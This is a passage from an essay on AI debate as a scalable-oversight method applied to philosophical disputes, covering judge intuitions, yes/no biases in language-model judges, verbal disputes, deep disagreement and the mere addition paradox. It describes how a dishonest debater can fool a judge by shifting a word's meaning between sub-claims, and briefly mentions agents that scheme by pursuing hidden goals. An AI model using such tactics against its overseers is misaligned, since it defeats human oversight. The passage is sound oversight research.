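| Newcomb's problem: a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted you would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Take only the closed box? | Yes, 31% | No, 39% |

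A philosopher chosen at random to judge Newcomb's problem or the teletransporter would be almost as likely to take one side as the other. If each case has a single right answer, at least 31% of the philosophers surveyed are wrong about Newcomb's problem and at least 35% are wrong about the teletransporter. For the experience machine, the minimum is only 13%, so replacing one philosopher with another as judge probably wouldn't change the verdict of a debate about it, whether or not the majority is right.

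The survey also recorded considered opinions, and some respondents will have answered against their first reaction because a theory persuaded them. A committed utilitarian may feel that the push is wrong and still answer "yes". Disagreement over Newcomb's problem could therefore come from different theories of rational choice or from different intuitions, and narrowing a debate to the case would not show which.

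### How both sides can cite good evidence

Knobe (2021) reviewed the research and concluded that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across both demographic groups and situations. Early studies that suggested otherwise attracted a lot of attention, but attempts to replicate the 2001 and 2008 results failed.

In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, which presents both sides of the dispute, Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich argue that Knobe relied on a selective sample of studies and that a wider sample shows significant variation between groups. They point to research on gender and moral intuitions, on culture and free will, and on the difference between philosophers and everyone else. They also led the study that found the same Gettier intuition in four countries. They accept that this intuition is widely shared but think many others are not.

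Machery and colleagues describe a robust body of evidence that intuitions about Saul Kripke's Gödel case vary between cultures. In the case, Kurt Gödel stole the proof of the incompleteness of arithmetic from a man named Schmidt. The question is whether someone who knows Gödel only as the man who proved the theorem is talking about the thief or about Schmidt when they use the name "Gödel". A debate about how names refer could well end with a dispute over this case, and its result might then depend on where the judge grew up.

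So the two sides are partly counting different intuitions, and they can also interpret the same data differently. Awad and colleagues' results are evidence of stability in how people rank the three trolley cases, but of variation in how many people accept each sacrifice. A change of wording can also make people less confident in a view without reversing it. If the average on a seven-point scale moves from 6 to 5, most people are still on the same side. But a debate protocol that turns the judge's confidence into a probability, as prover-estimator debate does, would still pass the difference up to the root question.

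Florian Cova and colleagues tested how often results in this field can be repeated. Twenty research teams in eight countries re-ran 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, and about 70% of the results held up. This is a good rate by the standards of psychology, and defenders of intuitions sometimes cite it. But a high replication rate means that researchers can trust the experiments, including those that show people making mistakes. If changing an irrelevant detail reliably changes people's answers, the experiment will replicate well because the error is systematic, so a successful replication can be evidence that judges are unreliable.

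The judge in a debate has to rule on one particular case, so researchers would do better to test that case than to rely on a general verdict about whether intuitions are stable. They could have several groups of people read the case in different wordings and orders, which takes little work compared with training a debater.

### When the judge is a model

The models that stand in for human judges in debate training can have wording effects of their own.

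404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a dilemma in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Someone who answers "no" when asked whether they would leave the call to help should answer "yes" when asked whether they would stay on the call instead of helping, but language models often answer "no" to both questions.

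*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, 285 people and four language models answered 13 moral dilemmas and some questions about cooperation. The models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did, whether or not the action would break a moral rule. They also leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. People did not show this bias. Both findings held up in a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third that used everyday conflicts from an internet forum.

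The bias toward answering "no" is better evidence of error than omission bias, the preference for doing nothing. A model that answers "no" to both questions about the roommate has contradicted itself, and we can see that without a moral theory. Omission bias might be a mistake, or it might reflect the view, held by many philosophers, that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Bob would need a moral premise to call it a bias in the footbridge case, just as Greene needed one about personal force.

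In the fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of the same model, Llama 3.1. The original version, trained only on text, showed neither bias, and nor did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. The version that the developer had trained further as a chatbot showed both. This is some reason for optimism about a debate judge trained on people's actual verdicts, which would have more in common with Centaur than with a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot asked to act as the judge would have the biases.

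Even a model that predicts people accurately will inherit any wording effect that people have. *A moral Turing test* reports an early example, in which two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced the human tendency to accept impersonal sacrifices more readily than personal ones. Accurate prediction can also make a small effect larger. Suppose that 55% of people call the push wrong under one wording and 45% do under another. A judge model that always gives the more common answer will say "wrong" every time under the first wording and never under the second, so a gap of ten percentage points becomes a gap of a hundred. Reporting the percentages instead, as in Irving's definition of the human oracle, avoids this amplification, but many training set-ups need a single winner.

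The choice of model also matters. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two older OpenAI models for advice on the footbridge case 1,000 times each. GPT-4o never advised pushing the man, while o1-mini advised it 40% of the time, opposed it 19% of the time, and refused to answer about a third of the time. With GPT-4o as judge, Alice could hardly have lost. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg report that models' answers about whom a driverless car should spare are so sensitive to the prompt that earlier conclusions about the models' moral views do not hold. More generally, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for known biases in judgement and decision-making, and their answers were consistent with those biases in 18% to 57% of situations.

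### What moves a model's yes or no

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) studied newer models and separated several causes that the earlier experiments had combined. He gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, and ran 1.35 million trials in total.

His basic method is to ask about the same act in two ways, such as "Do you approve of pushing him?" and "Do you oppose pushing him?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the push when favouring it means saying "yes", and p₋ the probability when favouring it means saying "no". Then

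stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1, and bias = p₊ − p₋.

Suppose a model answers "no" to each question 70% of the time. Then p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.7, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −0.4. Its answers reflect a preference for the word "no" rather than a view about the push. If the debate had asked only one of the questions, Alice would usually have won with the first and Bob with the second.

The model might tend to choose the word "no" or whichever answer comes last, so Huang also reversed the order of the answers. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, close to the limit of −1. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the answer's position for −0.21.

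In another set of trials he replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Some models preferred to agree with the question, whatever it was and whichever label meant agreement. The strongest example was GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest reasoning setting, with a pull of +0.42 towards agreement. Its bias on ordinary yes-or-no questions was close to zero, so a check that only reversed those questions would have missed the problem. With that model as judge, the debater whose position was stated as the leaf claim would have an advantage. That would be Alice if the claim were "it is wrong to push him" and Bob if it were "it is permissible to push him".

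Every configuration had at least one such bias, and newer models were not consistently better. More reasoning usually reduced the largest effects of words and positions but did not remove all of them. For example, Luna's preference for agreement fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

The effects were largest when the model was close to undecided. Huang models the probabilities as

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s),

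where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Here θ is the model's view of the act, from −1 to 1, which Huang measures separately with rating scales. The strength of the wording effect is m, and s describes how gradually the model moves from rejecting an act to accepting it. The following example uses invented values of 0.2 for both m and s.

| Model's view of the act (θ) | Favours it when that means "yes" | Favours it when that means "no" | Difference |
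|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0.4 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 0.8 (strongly in favour) | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

A test on easy questions would therefore make this model look almost unbiased. Huang found two models that showed little overall effect of the answer word, but for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini with minimal reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so its stability was genuine. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three, and Huang's analysis attributes its apparent stability to two large, opposing effects.

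Narrowing is likely to lead a debate to the questions where wording matters most. A debater who is losing on everything the judge feels sure about has an incentive to move to a claim the judge is undecided on and phrase it well. The average effect of wording on the judge across a random sample of moral questions would therefore understate the effect in such debates. Irving gave the same reason for measuring error rates on the questions that debaters actually reach.

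Huang also tested a way to remove the effect of the answer format. The model describes in its own words what it would do, and a second model records which option it chose. Two different recording models found a clear decision in about 97.5% of 23,035 such answers and never disagreed about its direction. The decisions had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the rating scales. A debate could use the same method at the leaf and call in a person when an answer contains no clear decision.

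Only the questions about the stories changed in all of these trials. Debaters can also change the story itself, for example by replacing the push with one of Greene's trapdoors, and no answer format would prevent that.

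## Separating disputes about words from disputes that remain

The Bengali speakers who seemed to judge Paul Jones's case differently from everyone else may have differed only over a word. Two debaters can also differ only over a word, in which case their intuitions don't conflict and the judge doesn't have to choose between them. Narrowing probably has the most to offer philosophy here, because a dispute that looked impossible to settle may turn out to be about usage, or about a fact that someone can look up.

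In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers describes a way to tell whether a dispute is verbal. He counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal if the two sides disagree about what some expression in it means, and that disagreement explains the whole dispute.

### The man and the squirrel

Chalmers takes his first example from William James. A man walks rapidly around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, so that the two always face each other with the trunk between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what you mean by "go round". The man is north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, so in one sense he does, but he is never beside or behind it, so in another sense he doesn't.

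James could state both meanings, but often nobody can. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the naturalist Linnaeus may agree about everything except what to call it, even if neither can define "fish". Chalmers's method therefore doesn't rely on definitions:

1. Bar the contested term, along with its undisputed synonyms.
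2. Ask the two sides to state, in the words they have left, a disagreement that is part of the original one.
3. If they can, continue with the new disagreement. If that also looks verbal, bar the term responsible and repeat.
4. If they can't, conclude that the dispute was verbal, unless they have simply run out of words for what is at issue.

As a rough test, a new disagreement is part of the old one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the old one too.

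Suppose Alice says the man goes round the squirrel and Bob says he doesn't. If we bar the phrase "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because they agree about every compass position and about which side of the squirrel faces the man. But if Bob believed that the squirrel had fallen behind and had its back to the man by the end, they would disagree about where the squirrel was, and someone could settle that by watching. So the same sentence can produce a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another.

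Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. A debate judge usually has to name a winner instead, and may have a defensible reason for choosing one. Suppose that everyone in the debaters' community uses "go round" in the compass sense. Alice's claim is then true, Bob has misunderstood the phrase, and the judge can confirm this by asking other speakers. Chalmers would still call the dispute verbal. The judge would be rewarding Alice for knowing what a phrase means, and would have learned nothing about the man or the squirrel.

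Sometimes the phrase itself matters. Chalmers mentions laws, contracts and promises, where people may need to know what counts as "murder" or "marriage" before they can decide what to do. If two people had bet on whether the man would go round the squirrel, the judge would be right to investigate how people use "go round".

### Whether a system that passes every test understands

A harder case shows what the method does when definitions are less tidy. Suppose an AI system answers medical questions as well as any doctor, explains its answers, and copes with patients unlike any it has met before. It has passed every behavioural test that anyone has given it. The root question is whether it understands medicine. Alice says it does and Bob says it doesn't, and after a few rounds each of them can only say that this is how it seems. (The debate is invented, but the steps are Chalmers's.)

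We now bar "understands", "comprehends" and "grasps", and ask Bob what he is denying. He could give any of several answers.

| What Bob says instead | What Alice replies | What they are left with |
|---|---|---|
| It will fail on some new kind of case. | It will pass. | A prediction, which further tests can check |
| It looks up stored answers. | It works them out from a model of the body. | A question about the mechanism, which researchers can investigate |
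| It has no conscious experience. | I agree, but it doesn't need any. | Possibly nothing except the word |
| It has no conscious experience. | I think it has. | A dispute about consciousness |

The first two answers replace a clash of intuitions with a factual question. Before the debaters investigate that question, the judge should ask whether the result would change their minds. If Bob would say the system doesn't understand, no matter what researchers found inside it, then he and Alice were not disagreeing about the mechanism. He may have come up with the mechanism as a reason after reacting to the case, as Haidt's participants did with their reasons.

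For the third row, we use what Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. We write "understanding₁" for what Alice means, the ability to answer, explain and apply, and "understanding₂" for what Bob means, that ability together with conscious experience. Alice and Bob agree that the system has understanding₁ and lacks understanding₂. They may still disagree about something else, such as whether a doctor needs understanding₂ to treat a frightened patient well. If they find no such disagreement, their dispute was verbal.

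Chalmers applies the same method to free will. One philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They may agree about how much moral responsibility goes with each ability.

Bob might insist that it is still an open question which of the two is *really* understanding. Chalmers doubts that anything important depends on the answer once people agree about what each kind can do and why each is valuable. He suggests asking which property can play a particular role. Hospital staff want to know what makes a diagnosis reliable, and someone worried about mistreating the system wants to know what makes it capable of suffering. These may be different properties, and neither question requires deciding which property to call "understanding".

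### Reaching bedrock

In the last row of the table, the debaters have to apply the method again. When we bar "conscious", Bob only restates his claim in related words, saying that the system has no experiences or that there is nothing it is like to be that system. If we bar those words too, he and Alice may agree on every sentence they can still form and yet disagree about the system. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute, a substantive disagreement that doesn't rest on a more basic one.

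The method cannot by itself establish that a dispute is bedrock. People may run out of words because their language has no more basic terms for a real disagreement, or because there was no real disagreement. Chalmers says we have to work out which by other means. Daniel Dennett argues that once we know how a system tells things apart, reports on its states and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Chalmers thinks a substantive question remains. Alice and Bob's debate about medicine could therefore turn into a debate about whether consciousness is a bedrock concept, which philosophers also disagree about.

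Chalmers expects few disputes to be bedrock disputes. If two people agree on everything about a vehicle except whether to call it a car, they are arguing about a word. His candidates for bedrock disputes include those about consciousness, existence and some moral uses of "ought".

The footbridge debate would reach that point quickly. If we bar "wrong", Alice says that nobody ought to push the man. If we also bar "ought", she can mention only things that Bob accepts too, such as the force of the shove and the number of survivors, yet they still disagree. Chalmers thinks it natural to treat such a dispute as substantive, though he notes that some moral subjectivists would call it verbal because they think it depends on whose preferences are at issue.

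The debate about Smith and the ten coins is more likely to dissolve. Let "knowledge₁" be justified true belief, and let "knowledge₂" also require that the belief isn't true merely by luck. Alice and Bob can agree that Smith has the first and lacks the second. If they then disagree about which kind we should look for when deciding whom to trust, that question is more useful than the one they began with. If they don't, the judge was only being asked what the English word "knows" means. Some philosophers would resist this result because they regard knowledge as a basic concept.

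A dispute is bedrock if nobody can say in more basic terms what it is about. It need not be a clash of brute intuitions, which are intuitions nobody can argue for. Chalmers's example is the consciousness of mice. One person may infer from their behaviour that mice are conscious, which is an argument, but the two sides still disagree about consciousness and not behaviour. Debaters who reach bedrock therefore have to stop looking for clearer words, but they can still give evidence.

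### Elimination compared with recursive debate

Chalmers's method and recursive debate both replace a large dispute with a more tractable one. Recursive debate does this by narrowing the claim. When Alice and Bob argued about how many primes there are up to 16, the range of numbers shrank in every round, while the word "prime" kept its meaning. Chalmers's method of elimination changes the vocabulary instead, and the new claim may be just as large as the old one. For example, replacing "the system understands medicine" with "the system is conscious" does not make the claim any smaller.

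The method also depends on people wanting to find out what they disagree about. A debater whose reward depends on the verdict may do better by leaving a word vague, and has no reason to offer a distinction that would end the debate in a draw.

Chalmers points out that agreement can also be merely verbal, when two people accept the same sentence but understand it differently. Suppose Alice and Bob both accept that "a system that understands medicine can be a good doctor". Alice means that ability is enough, and Bob means that ability with experience is enough. Since recursive debate continues only on disputed claims, nobody will examine this one, and the judge may take it as common ground.

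### A word that changes meaning between sub-claims

A dishonest debater can use such a word to support a false conclusion. Suppose Alice wants to show that switching off the medical system would wrong it, and argues as follows:

1. The system understands medicine.
2. Anything that understands medicine has experiences, and switching it off would wrong it.

If "understands" refers to ability, the first claim is true and the second doesn't follow from anything the debaters have agreed. If it refers to ability with conscious experience, the second claim is more plausible, but Bob rejects the first. No single meaning gives Alice an argument Bob has to accept. But she can switch to whichever meaning suits the claim under attack, as the dishonest debater did with the iceberg. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to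 a modest one when challenged.

Narrowing makes the manoeuvre easier because the judge sees a small piece of the argument without much of its context. Barnes and colleagues observe that the judge can't rule against everyone who says something ambiguous, since honest debaters inevitably do too.

Buhl and colleagues list this among the defeaters of their safety case, considerations that would undermine one of its claims. They note that a debater could produce an argument that only looks valid by defining a term differently in different sub-claims. This problem is more basic than a flaw that nobody can find, because even M, the full computation that examines every branch, might miss it if people are consulted only at the leaves. One judge would correctly accept the first claim in one sense, another might accept the second claim in the other sense, and M would combine the two answers. Examining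 more leaves would not help, because the mistake lies in how the answers are combined.

According to Buhl and colleagues, cross-examination avoids this failure but prover-estimator debate does not. They hoped that later protocols could combine the two. Suppose that in a prover-estimator debate, Bob reads "understands" in the conscious sense and gives the first claim a low probability. Alice says that his estimate is too low and defends the claim in the ability sense. The human judge agrees with her, and Bob is penalized.

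Cross-examination lets Bob ask an earlier copy of Alice whether a system without experiences could understand medicine. If the copy answers yes, he attacks the second claim, and if it answers no, he attacks the first.

This works well for a word with two meanings. Barnes and colleagues expected more trouble when a term has so many meanings that the debaters can't separate them within the text a judge has time to read. They also thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method. For example, a copy of Alice might reply that the question is badly framed and has no true-or-false answer. Bob can show the judge that reply if Alice later relies on the claim, so evasion is risky, but philosophers sometimes have good reasons for rejecting a question.

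The rules can also make an honest debater look inconsistent, because they let her opponent ask copies of her the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. Suppose Alice is honest and has a single, slightly vague idea of understanding, and each copy of her has an independent 10% chance of describing it in a way that conflicts with her usual answer. The chance that at least one of ten copies does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Chalmers's observation that many words lack clear definitions suggests that such conflicts would be more common with "understands" or "knows" than with "between 5 and 10".

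Cross-examination also settles what Alice means, which may differ from what the person who asked the root question meant. If she consistently defines understanding as ability, she can win the debate fairly, even though the person was asking about consciousness and will get a confident "yes".

### When the debaters share too little

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on what their terms mean, have checked the facts, and still disagree. Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) argues that some disagreements of this kind cannot be resolved by argument.

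He begins with an argument that works. One person wants to take a particular road so they can buy the fish last. The other says they should go to the supermarket last, because otherwise the ice cream will melt. Each remark counts as a reason only because both people know the roads, dislike rotten fish and want their ice cream frozen. They also need shared ways of settling disputes. People who disagree about a baseball player's record can look it up, but someone who asks why we should trust record books at all is not taking part in that argument.

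In a deep disagreement, the two sides lack this shared background. They differ over what Fogelin calls framework propositions, which normally guide an argument without being its subject. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and careful. For Fogelin, anger or stubbornness doesn't make a disagreement deep. Stubborn people reject reasons they would accept elsewhere, so their critics can still appeal to common ground.

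One of his examples is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents argue that quotas are unfair because they help some people who have suffered no disadvantage and burden others who never benefited from discrimination. Supporters can accept both points and reply that one group wronged another, so the wronged group is owed a remedy. Opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too, and historical records and statistics can't settle that disagreement.

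Fogelin thinks that bringing the hidden assumption into the open and debating it directly, as narrowing does, fails. In the abortion debate, for example, someone might say that a soul enters the embryo at about the time of conception. This claim rests on a whole religious tradition, whose beliefs, models and ways of living support each other. If he is right, a debate that follows one path will isolate the claim about the soul from most of what makes it credible to those who accept it. The opponent's view may also depend on a system of its own, so a judge who sees only the leaf claim would have to fill in one background or the other.

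The judge still gives a verdict at this point, where a conversation might get stuck. But only a judge who shares Alice's religious tradition will find her reasons strong. Fogelin adopts Wittgenstein's remark that persuasion begins where reasons end, and notes that people in an ordinary argument claim to be offering grounds that both sides can accept, a claim others can hold them to. Without such grounds, training would reward whichever debater was better at persuading the judge.

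### Suspending judgement

In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), Feldman thinks that Fogelin gives up too soon. He asks us to imagine two people who disagree about which team won the 1955 World Series. One finds support in a trusted encyclopedia, and the other finds support in an equally good one. Until they have a reason to prefer one source, both should suspend judgement, regardless of which book either of them read first or how much money they have bet.

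If two people who disagree about who won a contest both suspend judgement, they have resolved their disagreement, since neither still believes what the other denies, but they have not settled who won. Feldman argues that the same can happen with a framework proposition such as "groups can have moral claims". People can examine its consequences and the objections to it. Their evidence as a whole will support it, count against it or be neutral, and if it is neutral, the rational response is to suspend judgement. Failure to agree doesn't show that no rational resolution was available, because one side may have misjudged the evidence.

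We can treat two conflicting intuitions like the two encyclopedias only if we have some reason to think they are equally good sources. In that case, the fact that one intuition is mine would matter no more than the fact that I opened one book first. Encyclopedias have a record of being right about baseball, but nobody has a comparable record for people's reactions to the footbridge. Alice and Bob may each think their own intuition is the better evidence. Feldman's rule covers what they should do if the evidence is balanced, but the judge can't use it to decide whether it is.

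Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that Feldman has changed what "resolution" means. Feldman counts any consensus as resolution, including a shared decision to believe neither side. Henderson thinks Fogelin was concerned with something more substantial, building common ground from which people could go on arguing. She also says Fogelin can be read in two ways. Feldman attacks the claim that framework propositions are by nature beyond argument, but Fogelin could instead mean that argument fails because the particular people involved have too little in common, a difficulty that Feldman's reply leaves largely unanswered.

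The second reading suits debate better, because what counts as common ground depends on who is taking part. Turner and Wright make a related distinction between the claim that argument can't resolve some disputes and the stronger claim that nothing rational can. In *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, Godden uses cases mainly from Wittgenstein to argue that reason sometimes plays a part in resolving deep disagreements. So a debate that ends in deep disagreement is weak evidence that the question has no rational answer. It is better evidence that these debaters, before this judge, had run out of reasons that both sides would recognise.

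Suspending judgement also leaves practical questions open. Adams (2005) mentions capital punishment and the right to die among the disagreements that trouble people because someone has to decide. A court that is unsure whether an execution is wrong still has to allow or forbid it.

### A disagreement located but not decided

When the debate about the medical system stops at the question of consciousness, the judge still doesn't know whether the system understands medicine in Bob's sense. But the debaters may have established that it can diagnose patients, that it works from a model of the body, and that they disagree only about whether it has experiences. A hospital that cares only about accurate diagnoses can use these findings without a theory of consciousness. Someone deciding whether switching the system off would wrong it now knows that they first need to settle whether it has experiences.

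How much to trust this result depends on how hard the debaters looked. Chalmers regards almost any claim to have reached bedrock as tentative, since there may be an underlying disagreement that nobody has found yet. A weak debater might miss a factual question that a stronger one would have raised. If the protocol records only that Alice won, the people who asked the root question will see an answer about understanding without learning that it came from one judge's view of consciousness.

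## When each premise seems true but they cannot all be true

Alice and Bob's debate about the medical system ended in a bedrock dispute, but a judge can have trouble even without one. Several claims may each seem true to the same person even though they can't all be true. If a debate puts only one of them to the judge, the result will depend on which one it is. This is probably the most serious problem for narrowing in philosophy. Population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, has a well-known example.

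### Three worlds and four claims

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit found an argument for a conclusion he thought unacceptable, and named the conflict the mere addition paradox. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) gives a simpler version with three possible worlds. Each person's welfare is represented by a number, which is positive if their life is worth living and negative if it is worse than not living.

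| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Suppose the root question is whether a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one, and the debaters agree to test it on these worlds. Alice says that Z is better than A, and Bob says it isn't. Alice has three premises:

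- **The addition claim:** A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains a little and the extra people have lives worth living.
- **The equality claim:** Z is better than A+, because the same people have a higher total, a higher average and equal shares.
- **Transitivity:** if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

Bob relies on **the denial**, which is that Z is not better than A. He can't also accept all three of Alice's premises, because together they imply that Z is better. The general form of Alice's answer is that for any world full of happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

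Each of Alice's premises has its own support. In Parfit's original argument, adding the extra people doesn't affect the people already there, and he thought the larger world might then be neither better nor worse than A, nor exactly as good. Huemer gives the original million an extra point to avoid this reply. He then argues that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would prefer it out of self-interest. The original million would rather be at 101 than at 100, and the others would rather live at 1 than not live at all. Some philosophers think we shouldn't count the interests of people who exist in only one of the worlds, but they still have to count the million who gain.

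Higher total and average welfare presumably improve a world, so the equality claim could be false only if sharing welfare equally made the world worse, and almost nobody thinks equality is bad in itself.

Huemer offers two arguments for transitivity. In the first, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny to swap an apple for a plum, another to swap the plum for a pear, and a third to get the apple back. They could lose all their money this way, so their preferences seem irrational. In the second, P, Q, R and S are four unrelated things, and P is better than Q, Q than R, R than S, and S than P. Having P and R should then be better than having Q and S, because P is better than Q and R is better than S. But having Q and S should also be better than having P and R, because Q is better than R and S is better than P. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels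 both reject transitivity, though they acknowledge how strongly it appeals to people.

Bob has less to say in support of the denial. He asks the judge to compare a million wonderful lives with 100 million that are barely worth living, and most philosophers agree with him about which is better.

### How confident a judge can be in all four

Suppose the judge considers each claim separately and reports a credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. (The figures are invented as an illustration.)

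| Claim | Judge's credence | Highest credence the other three allow |
|---|---|---|
| Addition: A+ is better than A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Equality: Z is better than A+ | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Transitivity | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Denial: Z is not better than A | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The credences in the four population claims sum to 3.6, but they should sum to at most 3. The sum of a person's credences is the number of claims they should expect to be true, and at most three of these four can be true. For example, in a fair lottery with four tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.75 probability of losing. Those probabilities sum to 3, which is the number of losing tickets.

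The last column follows from a theorem that Ernest Adams and Howard Levine describe as elementary. A claim's uncertainty is the probability that it is false, and the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. Alice's premises have uncertainties of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.30, so the judge should be at least 70% confident that Z is better than A and at most 30% confident in the denial. But the judge was 90% confident in the denial. The same calculation shows that the judge's confidence in each of the other claims is too high given the remaining three, because any three of the four claims imply that the fourth is false.

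*Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion* reports a very small survey on a web forum for effective altruists. Fourteen readers gave median credences of 0.855, 0.90 and 0.98 to three premises nearly identical to Alice's. Only six gave a credence to the repugnant conclusion, and their median was 0.275, which leaves 0.725 for its denial. These four medians sum to 3.46, again above the limit of 3, although the means sum to 2.98, just below it.

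But the medians come from different people, and the six who rated the conclusion seem to have been fairly consistent. When the survey's author multiplied each person's credences in the three premises, the median product was also 0.275. Those six must have trusted the premises much less than the whole group did. Perhaps rating the conclusion made them reconsider the premises, or perhaps doubters were more willing to answer. Six people are too few to tell, but people who see all four claims at once may well be more consistent than a judge who sees only one.

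### The last argument wins

Alice opens the debate with her three premises. Bob has to dispute one and chooses the addition claim. If the debate ends there, the judge accepts the claim with a credence of 0.90, and Alice wins.

With another round, Bob can support his objection that A+ isn't better than A. His premises are that Z isn't better than A, that Z is better than A+, and that "better than" is transitive. Alice has to dispute one of these, and she chooses the first because she believes it is false. But the judge accepts that premise too, so Bob wins. In a third round, Alice would have to show that Z is better than A, which is the claim the debate started with. She could repeat her three premises and win again.

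Each argument overturns one of the four claims by using the other three, which the judge accepts, so whoever argues last wins. The depth limit or the person who picks the disputed claim would then determine the answer to the root question. A judge who reads the whole transcript might notice after two rounds that the claims conflict, but under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge focuses on the last round and must rule on one objection.

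Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end. They suggested asking for the judge's opinion at several points to see whether it settles. That test would detect the problem in a three-round debate. In a debate that stops after one round, the judge would seem to have a settled opinion, because nobody has given the argument that would change it.

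This problem did not arise in the example about counting primes. The judge had no opinion about how many primes there were, and correct checks of the counts could not contradict each other. Here the judge has an opinion about the root question before the debate starts, and it is as strong as the judge's opinion about the addition claim, so narrowing the debate to that claim has not produced an easier question.

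Prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the problem either. Bob may be confident that Z isn't better than A without knowing which of Alice's premises is false. Huemer accepts that this can be reasonable. For example, we know that things move even if we can't find the mistake in Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible.

Suppose Bob assigns a probability of only 0.10 to Z being better, as the judge would. His doubts about the three premises then have to add up to at least 0.90, so he might give each premise 0.70. Alice says that his estimate for transitivity is too low. The human answer is 0.95, so she gains 0.25. Checking every interval would have found the factor in the debate about the large number, but a judge who checks all three premises here will accept each of them. Bob can protect himself only by copying the judge's figures, and he then has to give at least 0.70 to a conclusion to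 which the judge gives only 0.10.

Irving's rules for systematic error at least prevent a false victory. If Alice defends the claim that Z is better, Bob can overrule the judge on one of her premises. If she defends the denial, he can overrule the judge on the denial itself. Neither answer wins, so the question stays open. The conflict also sets a minimum for the judge's error rate, as disagreement did in the trapdoor experiment. If the four claims have right answers, a judge who accepts them all is wrong about at least 25% of them.

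### Objecting to a combination

Irving and colleagues required AI debaters to show a flaw in only one of their opponent's points, which keeps debates short, whereas a team in competitive debating loses credit if it leaves any argument unanswered. They recognised that their rule works badly for a case built from several pieces of weak evidence, because each piece is open to doubt even if the case as a whole is strong. They suggested that debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it.

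If Alice states confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95, this rule protects her completely, since the judge agrees with all three. Bob objects to the combination. He wants to tell the judge, "If you accept these figures, you must give at least 0.70 to something you find almost incredible." For a debate to continue on that objection, its rules would have to let him challenge a set of claims even when he can't fault any one of them.

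The judge would also need to understand the calculation. Irving and colleagues noted that debaters may be able to combine evidence correctly only if the judge understands probabilistic reasoning, and that it might be impossible to convince a judge that an unfamiliar method is sound. Lottery tickets make it easy to explain why the probabilities of four claims that cannot all be true can add up to at most 3, but most problems of combining evidence are harder.

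*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes one of these harder problems, which arises when AI agents do the research to establish whether the next generation of agents is safe. Suppose the agents write ten papers, each providing evidence that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same false theory of how such agents behave, they may all be wrong.

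Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated judgements. Debate breaks a claim down into a deductive argument and treats putting the pieces back together as straightforward. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that several results can depend on each other as a group even if no two of them are correlated. Similarly, any three of the four population claims are compatible, so a judge who compared them in pairs would miss the conflict among all four.

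The claims also share the assumption that one world can be better than another overall. Peter Geach denied this, and so does Thomson, who described the footbridge case. They hold that something can be a good pen, or good for a particular person, but not simply good. Huemer doesn't try to refute them, but says he understands the question of which world is better and sees no linguistic confusion in it. If Geach and Thomson are right, the addition and equality claims fail for the same reason.

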